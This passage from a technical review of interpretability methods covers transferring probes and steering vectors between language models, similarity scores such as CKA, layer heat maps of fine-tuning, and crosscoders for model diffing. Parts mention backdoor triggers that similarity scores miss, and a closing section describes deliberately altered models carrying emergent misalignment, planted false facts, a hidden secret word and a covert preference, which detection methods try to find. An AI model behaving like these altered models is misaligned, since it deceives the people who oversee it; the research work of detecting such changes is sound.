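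It's unclear how much the choice of layers matters for steering. Sudakov and colleagues also trained a plain neural network on the activations from all layers at once, with no explicit matching. It predicted activations much less accurately than MATCHA but steered about as well, averaging 45, 57 and 49 per cent on the three collections. A map's accuracy at predicting activations is apparently a poor guide to how well it transfers this particular vector.

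### Choosing the pair

A similarity score for choosing pairs would have to predict success better than the identity of the target model does. With MATCHA, steering succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AdvBench when the target was Llama-3.2-1B, but only 13 per cent when it was Gemma 2 2B. The target alone accounts for more than half of the variance across the 42 pairs. Some models are probably easier to steer than others, whichever model the vector comes from. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the target mattered most when they fitted maps on general questions. A similarity score is useful for choosing a source only if it predicts which sources work better for a given target.

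An informal experiment, posted on a web forum by someone new to the field, directly compared similarity scores with how well probes transferred. It used debiased CKA, a corrected version of CKA, on five pairs of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The highest score between any two layers was 0.91 for the two Llama models and between 0.18 and 0.22 for the four pairs from different families. Probes transferred well between the Llama models. One that recognised sports news was 97 per cent accurate after transfer, compared with 98.6 per cent for one trained on the target model. Between Gemma and Qwen, the transferred sports probe was 71 per cent accurate, and a sentiment probe was no better than chance.

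The experiment measured transfer in only two of the five model pairs. Transfer worked better in the pair with the higher similarity score, but one could have predicted this just by knowing which two models came from the same family.

There is much more data on a different kind of outcome, how well pretrained models combine. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) computed similarity scores to predict which models would combine well, then measured how well each combination worked. They combined models in two ways: training a small adapter that brings an image model and a language model into a shared space, and merging two fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights.

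The image–text alignment test used 72 pairs, and the outcome was how often the correct caption ranked first for a picture. The merging test used 14 image models, each fine-tuned on eight tasks. Merging every pair of fine-tuned versions gave 28 merges per model, or 392 in total, and the outcome was how much of the original performance the merged model kept. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

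| Score | Image–text alignment (Flickr30k) | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| COMPASS | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each score accounts for. For merging, nearest-neighbour overlap accounts for 45 per cent of the variation, but CKA accounts for only 6 per cent. The overlap results hardly changed when the researchers counted 20, 50 or 100 neighbours instead of 10.

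COMPASS, their own score, multiplies a pair's overlap by a "ceiling", the average overlap between models trained in the same two ways as that pair. They motivate the ceiling by assuming that each training method pushes a model toward an ideal list of neighbours for every input, and that the two methods' ideal lists differ in a share $\gamma$ of their entries. If both models reach their ideals, their overlap can't exceed $1-\gamma$, however long they train. If they fall short, the limit rises by each model's distance from its ideal.

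This argument limits how much two models' neighbours can agree, but only the correlations are evidence that agreement makes a combination work. Part of COMPASS's success comes from averages over types of model, so it would be useful to know how well model type alone predicts the outcome. The 392 merges also aren't independent, because they come from only 14 base models.

None of these outcomes is an interpretability result, and the image–text test favours nearest-neighbour overlap. The combined system ranks captions by how close they are to the picture in the shared space, so it isn't surprising that a score based on neighbours predicts its performance better than one based on overall geometry. Probes and steering vectors depend on directions, so matching neighbours are less relevant to them. The merging result is less open to this objection, but the merged models are versions of one base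 model, which makes them unusually closely related.

Gröger and colleagues also found that the overlap between randomly initialised networks correlates with the overlap between their trained versions, at 0.91 across 42 pairs of language-model families. This suggests that overlap partly reflects things unrelated to what models learn. The overlap between untrained networks must come from the inputs and the architectures. If these also account for much of the overlap between trained models, a high score is weaker evidence that a learned feature will carry over.

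Even a good similarity score for pairs of models would not reflect the choice of prompts used to fit the map, which accounted for most of the difference in recovery in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments.

### Rankings that depend on the data

A similarity score describes two models on a particular set of inputs, and which models score as most similar can change with the inputs. Suppose model A separates texts by both topic and sentiment, model B only by topic, and model C only by sentiment. On a mixture of news, recipes and computer code, A will probably look more like B. On film reviews, where the topic hardly varies, it will look more like C. Someone who wants to transfer a sentiment probe to A would wrongly choose B as the source if they computed the scores on the mixture.

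Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets*, measured the similarity of many pairs of vision models on several sets of images and tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on another. Relative similarity was more consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than for image classifiers or models trained on images with captions. How well similarity corresponded to the models' behaviour on a task also depended on the dataset.

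CKA scores for language models may also depend heavily on the inputs. Armstrong and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.84 on questions from nine domains, mostly between models from different families, while the highest score between families in the forum experiment was 0.22, on ordinary text. The two experiments used different models and different versions of CKA, but the inputs could explain much of the gap. Almost any language model would separate questions from nine domains into groups, and CKA gives most weight to such large differences. A researcher should therefore at least compute the score on inputs that vary in the property the tool concerns.

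The number of inputs can distort a ranking too. In each of the two tables that CKA compares, the diagonal holds every input's inner product with itself, which is always positive. Two tables therefore have something in common even if the models are unrelated, and with few inputs the diagonal makes up a large part of the total. For unrelated activations of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, spread evenly in all directions, the expected CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly

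$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n}\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_2+n}} .$$

Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 inputs to compare a target that has 1,000 dimensions with two models unrelated to it. The expected score is 0.50 for a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.63 for one with 4,000, so the wider model wrongly looks like the better source. With 100,000 inputs, the expected scores fall to about 0.01 and 0.02. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the bias smaller. It also makes the bias differ between layers of the same width, so the bias can affect the choice of layer.

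Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared brain recordings, which have many dimensions and few samples, with artificial networks in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Ordinary CKA gave high scores even to random data, and shuffling the real data hardly changed the scores. They concluded that ordinary CKA scores aren't directly comparable across representations of different sizes when samples are scarce.

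Debiased CKA corrects for this. One sets the diagonals of both tables to zero, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the inner product in the usual formula with

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term compares the remaining entries, and the other two do the centring. The score is $h(K,L)/\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. For unrelated models, $h(K,L)$ averages zero whatever their widths, so width no longer inflates the score. However, the correction doesn't make CKA more sensitive to features with little variance.

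## Layer-by-layer similarity scores as a way to locate what changed

Similarity scores are a poor guide to which results transfer, but researchers can also use them to look for differences between two closely related models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the scores reliably show which layers changed, they could keep the existing findings about the base model and re-examine only those layers.

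### Making and reading a heat map

A heat map shows the similarity score between each layer of one model and each layer of the other, computed on the same inputs. Models with $n_1$ and $n_2$ layers give an $n_1\times n_2$ table of scores, in which brighter cells mark more similar layers.

If the models have the same number of layers, the diagonal of this heat map gives the similarity between each layer and its counterpart, which one can plot against depth.

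Heat maps of layer similarity usually have a bright diagonal even when the models were trained independently. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) presents heat maps for 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, based on nearest-neighbour overlap on 2,048 web texts. In every pair, layers at similar relative depths resembled each other more than layers at different depths. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

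A map comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is therefore informative where it departs from a bright diagonal. If the row for a fine-tuned layer is dark all the way across, that layer resembles no layer of the base model. A bright square means several consecutive layers have nearly the same representation.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, give a good example. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model similar to BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then computed CKA on the activations at the classification token, a special token whose final activation the model uses to choose its answer. They made four maps:

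- Base model against itself: similarity fell gradually as the layers got further apart.
- Fine-tuned model against base model: the later fine-tuned layers resembled no layer of the base model.
- Fine-tuned model against itself: there were two bright squares, one covering roughly the first 10 layers and the other the last 14.
- Two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds: the same two squares appeared.

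Comparing fine-tuning runs with different seeds provides the baseline. Any further training changes a model's activations somewhat, so a low score between the base and fine-tuned models could reflect random drift. If two fine-tuned models differ from each other as much as they differ from the base model, the change depends largely on the run. In ALBERT, the late layers of the two runs resembled each other but not the base model, so fine-tuning had changed both in much the same way. Phang and colleagues think this is probably because both runs started from the same pretrained weights.

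A low similarity score can also be an artefact. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) compares the input and output of the first layer in RoBERTa, another BERT-type model, and finds a CKA near zero. Before the first layer, the classification token has the same activation for every text, so when CKA subtracts the average, only zeros are left to compare. Adding the first layer to the fine-tuned layers changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

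### BERT before and after fine-tuning

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) uses RSA on the activations of 5,000 tokens to compare each layer of 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning. The three fine-tuning tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and working out the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing).

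The early layers hardly changed in any task. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original, with a margin of 0.02 across three BERT models pretrained from scratch. After SQuAD, similarity dropped steeply beyond layer 7, and after dependency parsing it began to fall at layer 4 or 5.

They checked this by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning and training only the rest. Performance on MNLI held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. On SQuAD it dropped clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and on dependency parsing it dropped with even fewer layers frozen. The order of the tasks matched the RSA curves, so the curves showed roughly how much of the network each task needed to change. But freezing shows only where a change is needed, and a model that can change every layer may also make changes it doesn't need.

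The size of the change also depended on the inputs. The MNLI and SQuAD models differed much more from the original BERT on examples from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences. A researcher who compared them only on Wikipedia would have underestimated how much fine-tuning changed the models.

Phang and colleagues extended their comparison to twelve tasks. The two bright squares appeared in nearly every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model, but mostly not in ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining objective. If the late layers have almost the same representation, some of them should be removable. To test this, the researchers fed earlier activations directly into the final classifier without further training. A RoBERTa model for classifying Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them, whereas ELECTRA models performed extremely badly with almost any number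 of layers removed. So the heat maps correctly indicated which models could work without some of their late layers.

They also trained new classifiers on intermediate layers of the untuned models, and these did much worse than classifiers on the fine-tuned layers. The change seen in the maps therefore mattered for the tasks, which the maps alone could not have shown.

### A bright block caused by a few images

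In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used heat maps of the similarity between layers to study how size affects image classifiers. When they made the networks wider or deeper, a large bright square appeared across many consecutive layers. It also appeared in narrower networks when they reduced the training data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its data. They could remove some of the layers in the square with little loss of accuracy.

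Between networks that differed only in random seed, the layers outside the block were fairly similar, but those inside it were highly dissimilar. Someone looking for differences between two such networks would see a large dark area and might conclude that the networks process images quite differently inside the block.

The explanation lies in how CKA weights the principal components. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the normalised components of the two representations, each with one entry per input, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the amounts of variance they account for, then

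$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

When one component accounts for nearly all the variance in both representations, CKA reduces to $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$, which compares only that component. Nguyen and colleagues found such a component in the layers inside the block, and the block nearly disappeared when they removed it.

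In a follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images with unusually large activations. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another with a different seed they had white ones. The block disappeared in all three networks they examined when they left out the 10 per cent of images with the most influence on the component. In one of them, leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

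A few inputs can have this much influence because the formula squares the variances. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have activations 30 times as long as the rest, all in a direction that the other images don't use. After centring, that direction has a total squared length of about 8,900, and the other 990 images have at most 990. Two layers that agree about the 10 images then have a CKA of at least

$$\frac{8900^2}{8900^2+990^2}\approx 0.99,$$

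even if they arrange the other 990 in unrelated ways. If the layers disagree about which images are extreme, the score can be close to zero although they treat nearly all the images alike.

Kissane and colleagues found that language models also have unusually large activations, so anyone who makes a heat map for a language model should recompute it without the inputs that have the largest activations.

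### Recent studies of fine-tuned language models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo 2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The drop may involve only a few directions, because the paper also found that activations in the last fifth of the layers are concentrated in far fewer dimensions than those in the middle layers.

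They repeated the analysis with different random seeds and report that the differences are statistically significant. But they used released models, each with a single instruction-tuned version, so repeating the analysis doesn't show how much two separate runs of instruction tuning would differ. They also excluded models trained on human preferences, although developers often use that kind of training for safety.

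To check whether the late layers matter most, they swapped blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The largest difference is three questions in a thousand, so the swaps are weak evidence about how much any layer matters.

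Their other test had larger effects. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, and added these to only some layers. On GSM8K arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 per cent with additions in one of five segments and 28 per cent with additions everywhere. Zhao and colleagues call this segment upper-middle, although in their notation it is the second from the input. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 48 per cent when they trained the fifth of ten segments and 38 per cent when they trained the last. These results suggest that the middle layers are good to train, even though CKA barely changes there. But the LoRA runs are new training, so they don't show which layers made the released models follow instructions.

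Two other studies used better baselines for fine-tuning. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, and a variant that outputs continuous numbers instead of discrete action tokens. Their average activations differed mainly in the final third of the layers. The researchers also compared four copies of the variant, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks. The copies' cosine similarity was at least 0.998 in a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 in the last, so they differed much less from each other than the variant did from the original. The researchers could therefore attribute most of the late change to the output format rather than the choice of tasks.

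*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that CKA, measured on 150 prompts, dropped most at a model's third-to-last layer. The pattern across layers was almost identical in three fine-tuning runs with different seeds and on paraphrased prompts, with a correlation of 0.99 in each case. The location of the drop is therefore reproducible, but its size still has no baseline because these correlations don't measure how similar the three fine-tuned models are to each other. The researchers call this evidence correlational.

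Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most are also the ones that matter most for the task. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. To find the important components, they scored every connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

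$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal L(x)\cdot\Delta a_v(x)\big]\Big| .$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and $\Delta a_v$ is how much the input to $v$ changes when $u$ receives a corrupted prompt, such as a review with the emotional words masked. The product estimates the effect on the answer without a separate run for each connection. Keeping only the components in the 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90 per cent of performance. The researchers also checked the estimate by replacing the signals in those connections, which hurt performance much more than replacing those in the same number of random connections.

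The important components were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance. However, their score identifies everything the fine-tuned model needs for translation, including components it inherited unchanged from the base model, so the mismatch doesn't show that the changes in the late layers are unimportant. To find out, one would have to undo the change in a layer and see how much of the fine-tuned behaviour disappears.

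Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They put the original version of a few adjacent layers back into a fine-tuned model and measured how much its loss on the new task rose. They tried to predict the result from the model *before* fine-tuning, using the average CKA between each layer and its neighbours. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between this average and the loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. So fine-tuning depended most on layers where the representation already changed quickly from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were mainly layers 8 to 14, well before the late layers where Zhao and Li and their colleagues saw the largest changes in other fine-tuned models.

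This is some of the best evidence that CKA can locate important layers, but it has weaknesses. Neighbouring layers have similar values on both measures, so a model with 32 layers provides far fewer than 32 independent observations. The relationship was also weak or absent in the base version of Llama-2-7B, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. Liu and colleagues tested the identified layers by freezing them while fine-tuning on data that contained a backdoor, which reduced the attack's success rate by up to 40 per cent.

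### Why a drop and a flat score are different evidence

A low score, compared with a suitable baseline, is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech, names, grammatical roles and other linguistic properties, and most of them did only slightly worse on the fine-tuned BERT models than on the original. The lower similarity in the late layers was therefore mostly not caused by the loss of this information.

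The drop may appear in a later layer than the one fine-tuning altered, because later layers inherit any earlier change through the residual stream and can amplify it. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature at layer 10 with a hundredth of the variance of the one existing feature, which hardly affects CKA. If layer 25 makes the new feature ten times as large, the variances become equal and CKA falls to about 0.71. The heat map would suggest that layer 25 changed, although fine-tuning changed only layer 10. Swapping layers between the two models would reveal the mistake, because restoring the old layer 25 would have no effect.

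A high score is much weaker evidence that nothing changed, since a feature with little variance barely affects CKA. The middle of the largest OLMo 2 model scores 0.98, but if one direction dominates a layer, fine-tuning could add a new direction with a fifth as much variance and CKA would still be 0.98. A feature that size could easily be what makes the model follow instructions or refuse a request.

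The scores also miss any change that the chosen inputs don't trigger. A model with a backdoor may have almost the same activations as its base model on all text without the trigger, so a researcher who doesn't know the trigger could see high similarity scores at every layer.

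## Crosscoders comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

A heat map can show at best which layers fine-tuning changed. A researcher needs to know which *features* changed, including those with too little variance to affect CKA, to decide which findings about a base model still hold in its chat version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare finding these changes to software review, where engineers check what has changed since an earlier version instead of rereading the whole program. Their tool, the crosscoder, is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on both models at once. An SAE trained only on the base model often works in the chat model too, but it has no entries for features found only in the chat model, which a crosscoder can include.

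### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder for a base model and its chat version works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text $x$ and record their activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$.
2. Combine the two into a single activity for each feature $j$:
$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\big).$$
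3. Reconstruct each model's activation from the same activities, with a separate decoder direction for each model:
$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}.$$
4. Train all the weights to minimise the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty of strength $\mu$:
$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

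If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction does nothing useful and the penalty shrinks it toward zero. One can therefore sort features by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

Suppose one feature responds to requests for dangerous instructions, and its direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. When its activity is 3, it adds a vector of length 6 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.3 to the base reconstruction. Its $\Delta$ is $\frac12(1+1.9/2)=0.975$. A feature for capital cities, whose direction has length 2 in the chat model and 1.9 in the base model, has a $\Delta$ of 0.525. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas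 and colleagues (2025) call a feature chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. This means a chat-only feature's base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three distinct groups, those shared by both models and 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. Some of the exclusive features made sense, such as base-only features for conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways Claude is trained not to. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't readily interpret most of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on a lot of text and respond to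 several unrelated things.

The shared features nearly always had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A steering vector for such a feature could fail in the chat model even though the feature counts as shared under the length test, so anyone transferring a direction should also check the angle between the two models' directions.

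### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can make a concept look new when both models have it. This happens in two ways.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Take a concept that is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and suppose that when present it contributes a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder's feature contributes $C$ and $B$ to the two reconstructions, its share of the loss is

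$$(4-C)^2+(1-B)^2+\mu(C+B).$$

The minimum is at $C=4-\mu/2$ and $B=1-\mu/2$, with negative values replaced by zero. When $\mu=2$, $C$ is 3 and $B$ is 0. The feature's $\Delta$ is therefore 1, the value for a feature absent from the base model, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of its strength in the fine-tuned model.

The three neat groups are partly a product of the training objective, which penalises the sum of the lengths of the base and chat directions and so pushes small directions all the way to zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalise $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. If the chat direction has length 2, shrinking a base direction from 0.1 to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.0025.

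The second error is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with activation $\alpha$. The crosscoder can use either one shared feature or a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, proportional to $\alpha(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$, because the separate features contribute $\alpha\|d^{\text{base}}\|$ and $\alpha\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, but using separate features makes it look as if fine-tuning removed the concept and then added it again.

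To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. They take the feature's chat direction $d$ and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

They do this for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. For shrinkage, the targets are what remains of each activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution. In the example above, the remainder has length 1 in the base model and 4 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.25. For decoupling, the targets are the crosscoder's full reconstructions, where the base-only twin supplies the missing concept and brings the ratio close to 1. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. A concept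 with a tenth of its chat strength in the base model could pass, so "chat-specific" means much stronger in the chat model, but not necessarily absent from the base model.

Their remedy is to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the lengths of directions. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets all other activities to zero. Small directions can now keep their proper length, and a decoupled concept takes up two of the $nk$ places instead of one.

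They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table gives the number of features that the length test marks as new in the fine-tuned model, and the share of these that are false positives. A feature counts as a false positive if its ratio of base to fine-tuned strength exceeds 0.6.

| Models compared | New features, penalty | False | New features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
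| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK marks far fewer features as new, but more of its features really are specific to the chat model. Of the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with only 13 with the penalty. Only 134 BatchTopK features reach the 0.9 cut-off, so the length test misses more than half of the 301 at that cut-off. After the medical training, 13 features had both ratios below 0.2, so the zeros in the last two rows don't mean that nothing changed.

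In the Gemma crosscoder with the penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so not all of the pairs were plain decoupling. The two models apparently represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. A probe for such a concept might transfer from the base model to the chat model, but a claim about when the model uses the concept would not.

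A shared feature's directions in the two models still need to be compared when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. Only 61 per cent of its shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, compared with 90 per cent for the crosscoder with the penalty.

### Whether the chat features affect the output

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features in Gemma are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and another to false claims by the user. A fourth responds much more strongly when a user asks the model "When were you scared?" than when the user asks "When are people scared?". Adding the harmful-request direction to the prompt "How do I make cheese?" made the chat model say it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home, although it then explained the process in general terms.

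To test many features at once, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They took the base model's activation $h^{\text{base}}$, added the chat contributions of a set $S$ of features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result:

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They then used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. If the features in $S$ cause the difference between the models, adding them should shrink this distance.

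They ranked the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the distance by 50 per cent over the first nine tokens measured in each reply, and the bottom half by only 6 per cent. With the penalty, the top half reduced it no more than the bottom half. When they ranked those features by the two ratios instead, the top half reduced the distance almost as much as with BatchTopK. The crosscoder with the penalty had therefore found useful features too, but the length test didn't identify them.

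This is good evidence that BatchTopK's ranking reflects a real difference between the models. But each half contains 1,588 features, most of which are below the 0.9 cut-off, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 134 chat-only features contribute. Copying the chat model's own activations only at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, worked as well as using the top half, or slightly better. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on these markers. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that their instruction-following vectors transferred poorly because they had fitted their maps on text without such markers.

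The experiment also shows that at least as much of the difference in behaviour lies outside the crosscoder's dictionary as inside it. Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the distance by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens but by 59 per cent over full replies. Swapping only the reconstruction errors, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to explain, reduced it slightly more over full replies. A researcher therefore can't assume that everything outside the list of new features works in the chat model as it did in the base model.

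Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new situations. They also wonder whether a crosscoder is necessary, since one could compute the same ratios for the features of other kinds of dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use an SAE instead. They start with one trained on the original model, train it further for the fine-tuned model, and track how its features change.

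### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK reduces false discoveries partly by favouring shared features. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and a chat-only feature lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because it lowers the total error by 1.2. They also tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling.

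This bias matters most after narrow fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on one specific kind of data, such as bad medical advice. The change may affect behaviour a great deal but add little variance. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore also train the crosscoder to predict the *difference* between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|\big(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

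Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the set of features not reserved for shared concepts.

Suppose both models represent the topic of a text with a vector of length 10, and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5. Ignoring the new vector adds 0.25 to the ordinary reconstruction error, out of a total squared length of 200.25 across both models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels the topic vector and leaves only the new vector.

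Two other changes keep shared concepts from crowding out new ones. Kassem and colleagues reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and set a separate, lower limit on how many of the remaining features can be active at once. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers should reveal what the fine-tuning changed, even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

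They tested the method on ten deliberately altered models with up to 9 billion parameters:

- Six models had been through training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment.
- Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had in fact rejected.
- One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold".
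- One had acquired a liking for cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers took the three non-shared features whose lengths were most unequal between the base and fine-tuned models. They steered with these features and looked at the texts on which they were most active, counting a success if at least one feature passed both checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared features but no difference loss succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, because the paper lists five successes for one version but gives the total as four.

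The false facts were the clearest successes. When the researchers steered with the Kansas feature, the model mentioned voters' approval of the ban in response to unrelated prompts. In the misaligned models, one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and a second controlled refusals. The cat model was a weaker success, because steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts and made the base model talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. Most of these judgements are qualitative, so the count of ten depends on how strictly one applies the criterion.

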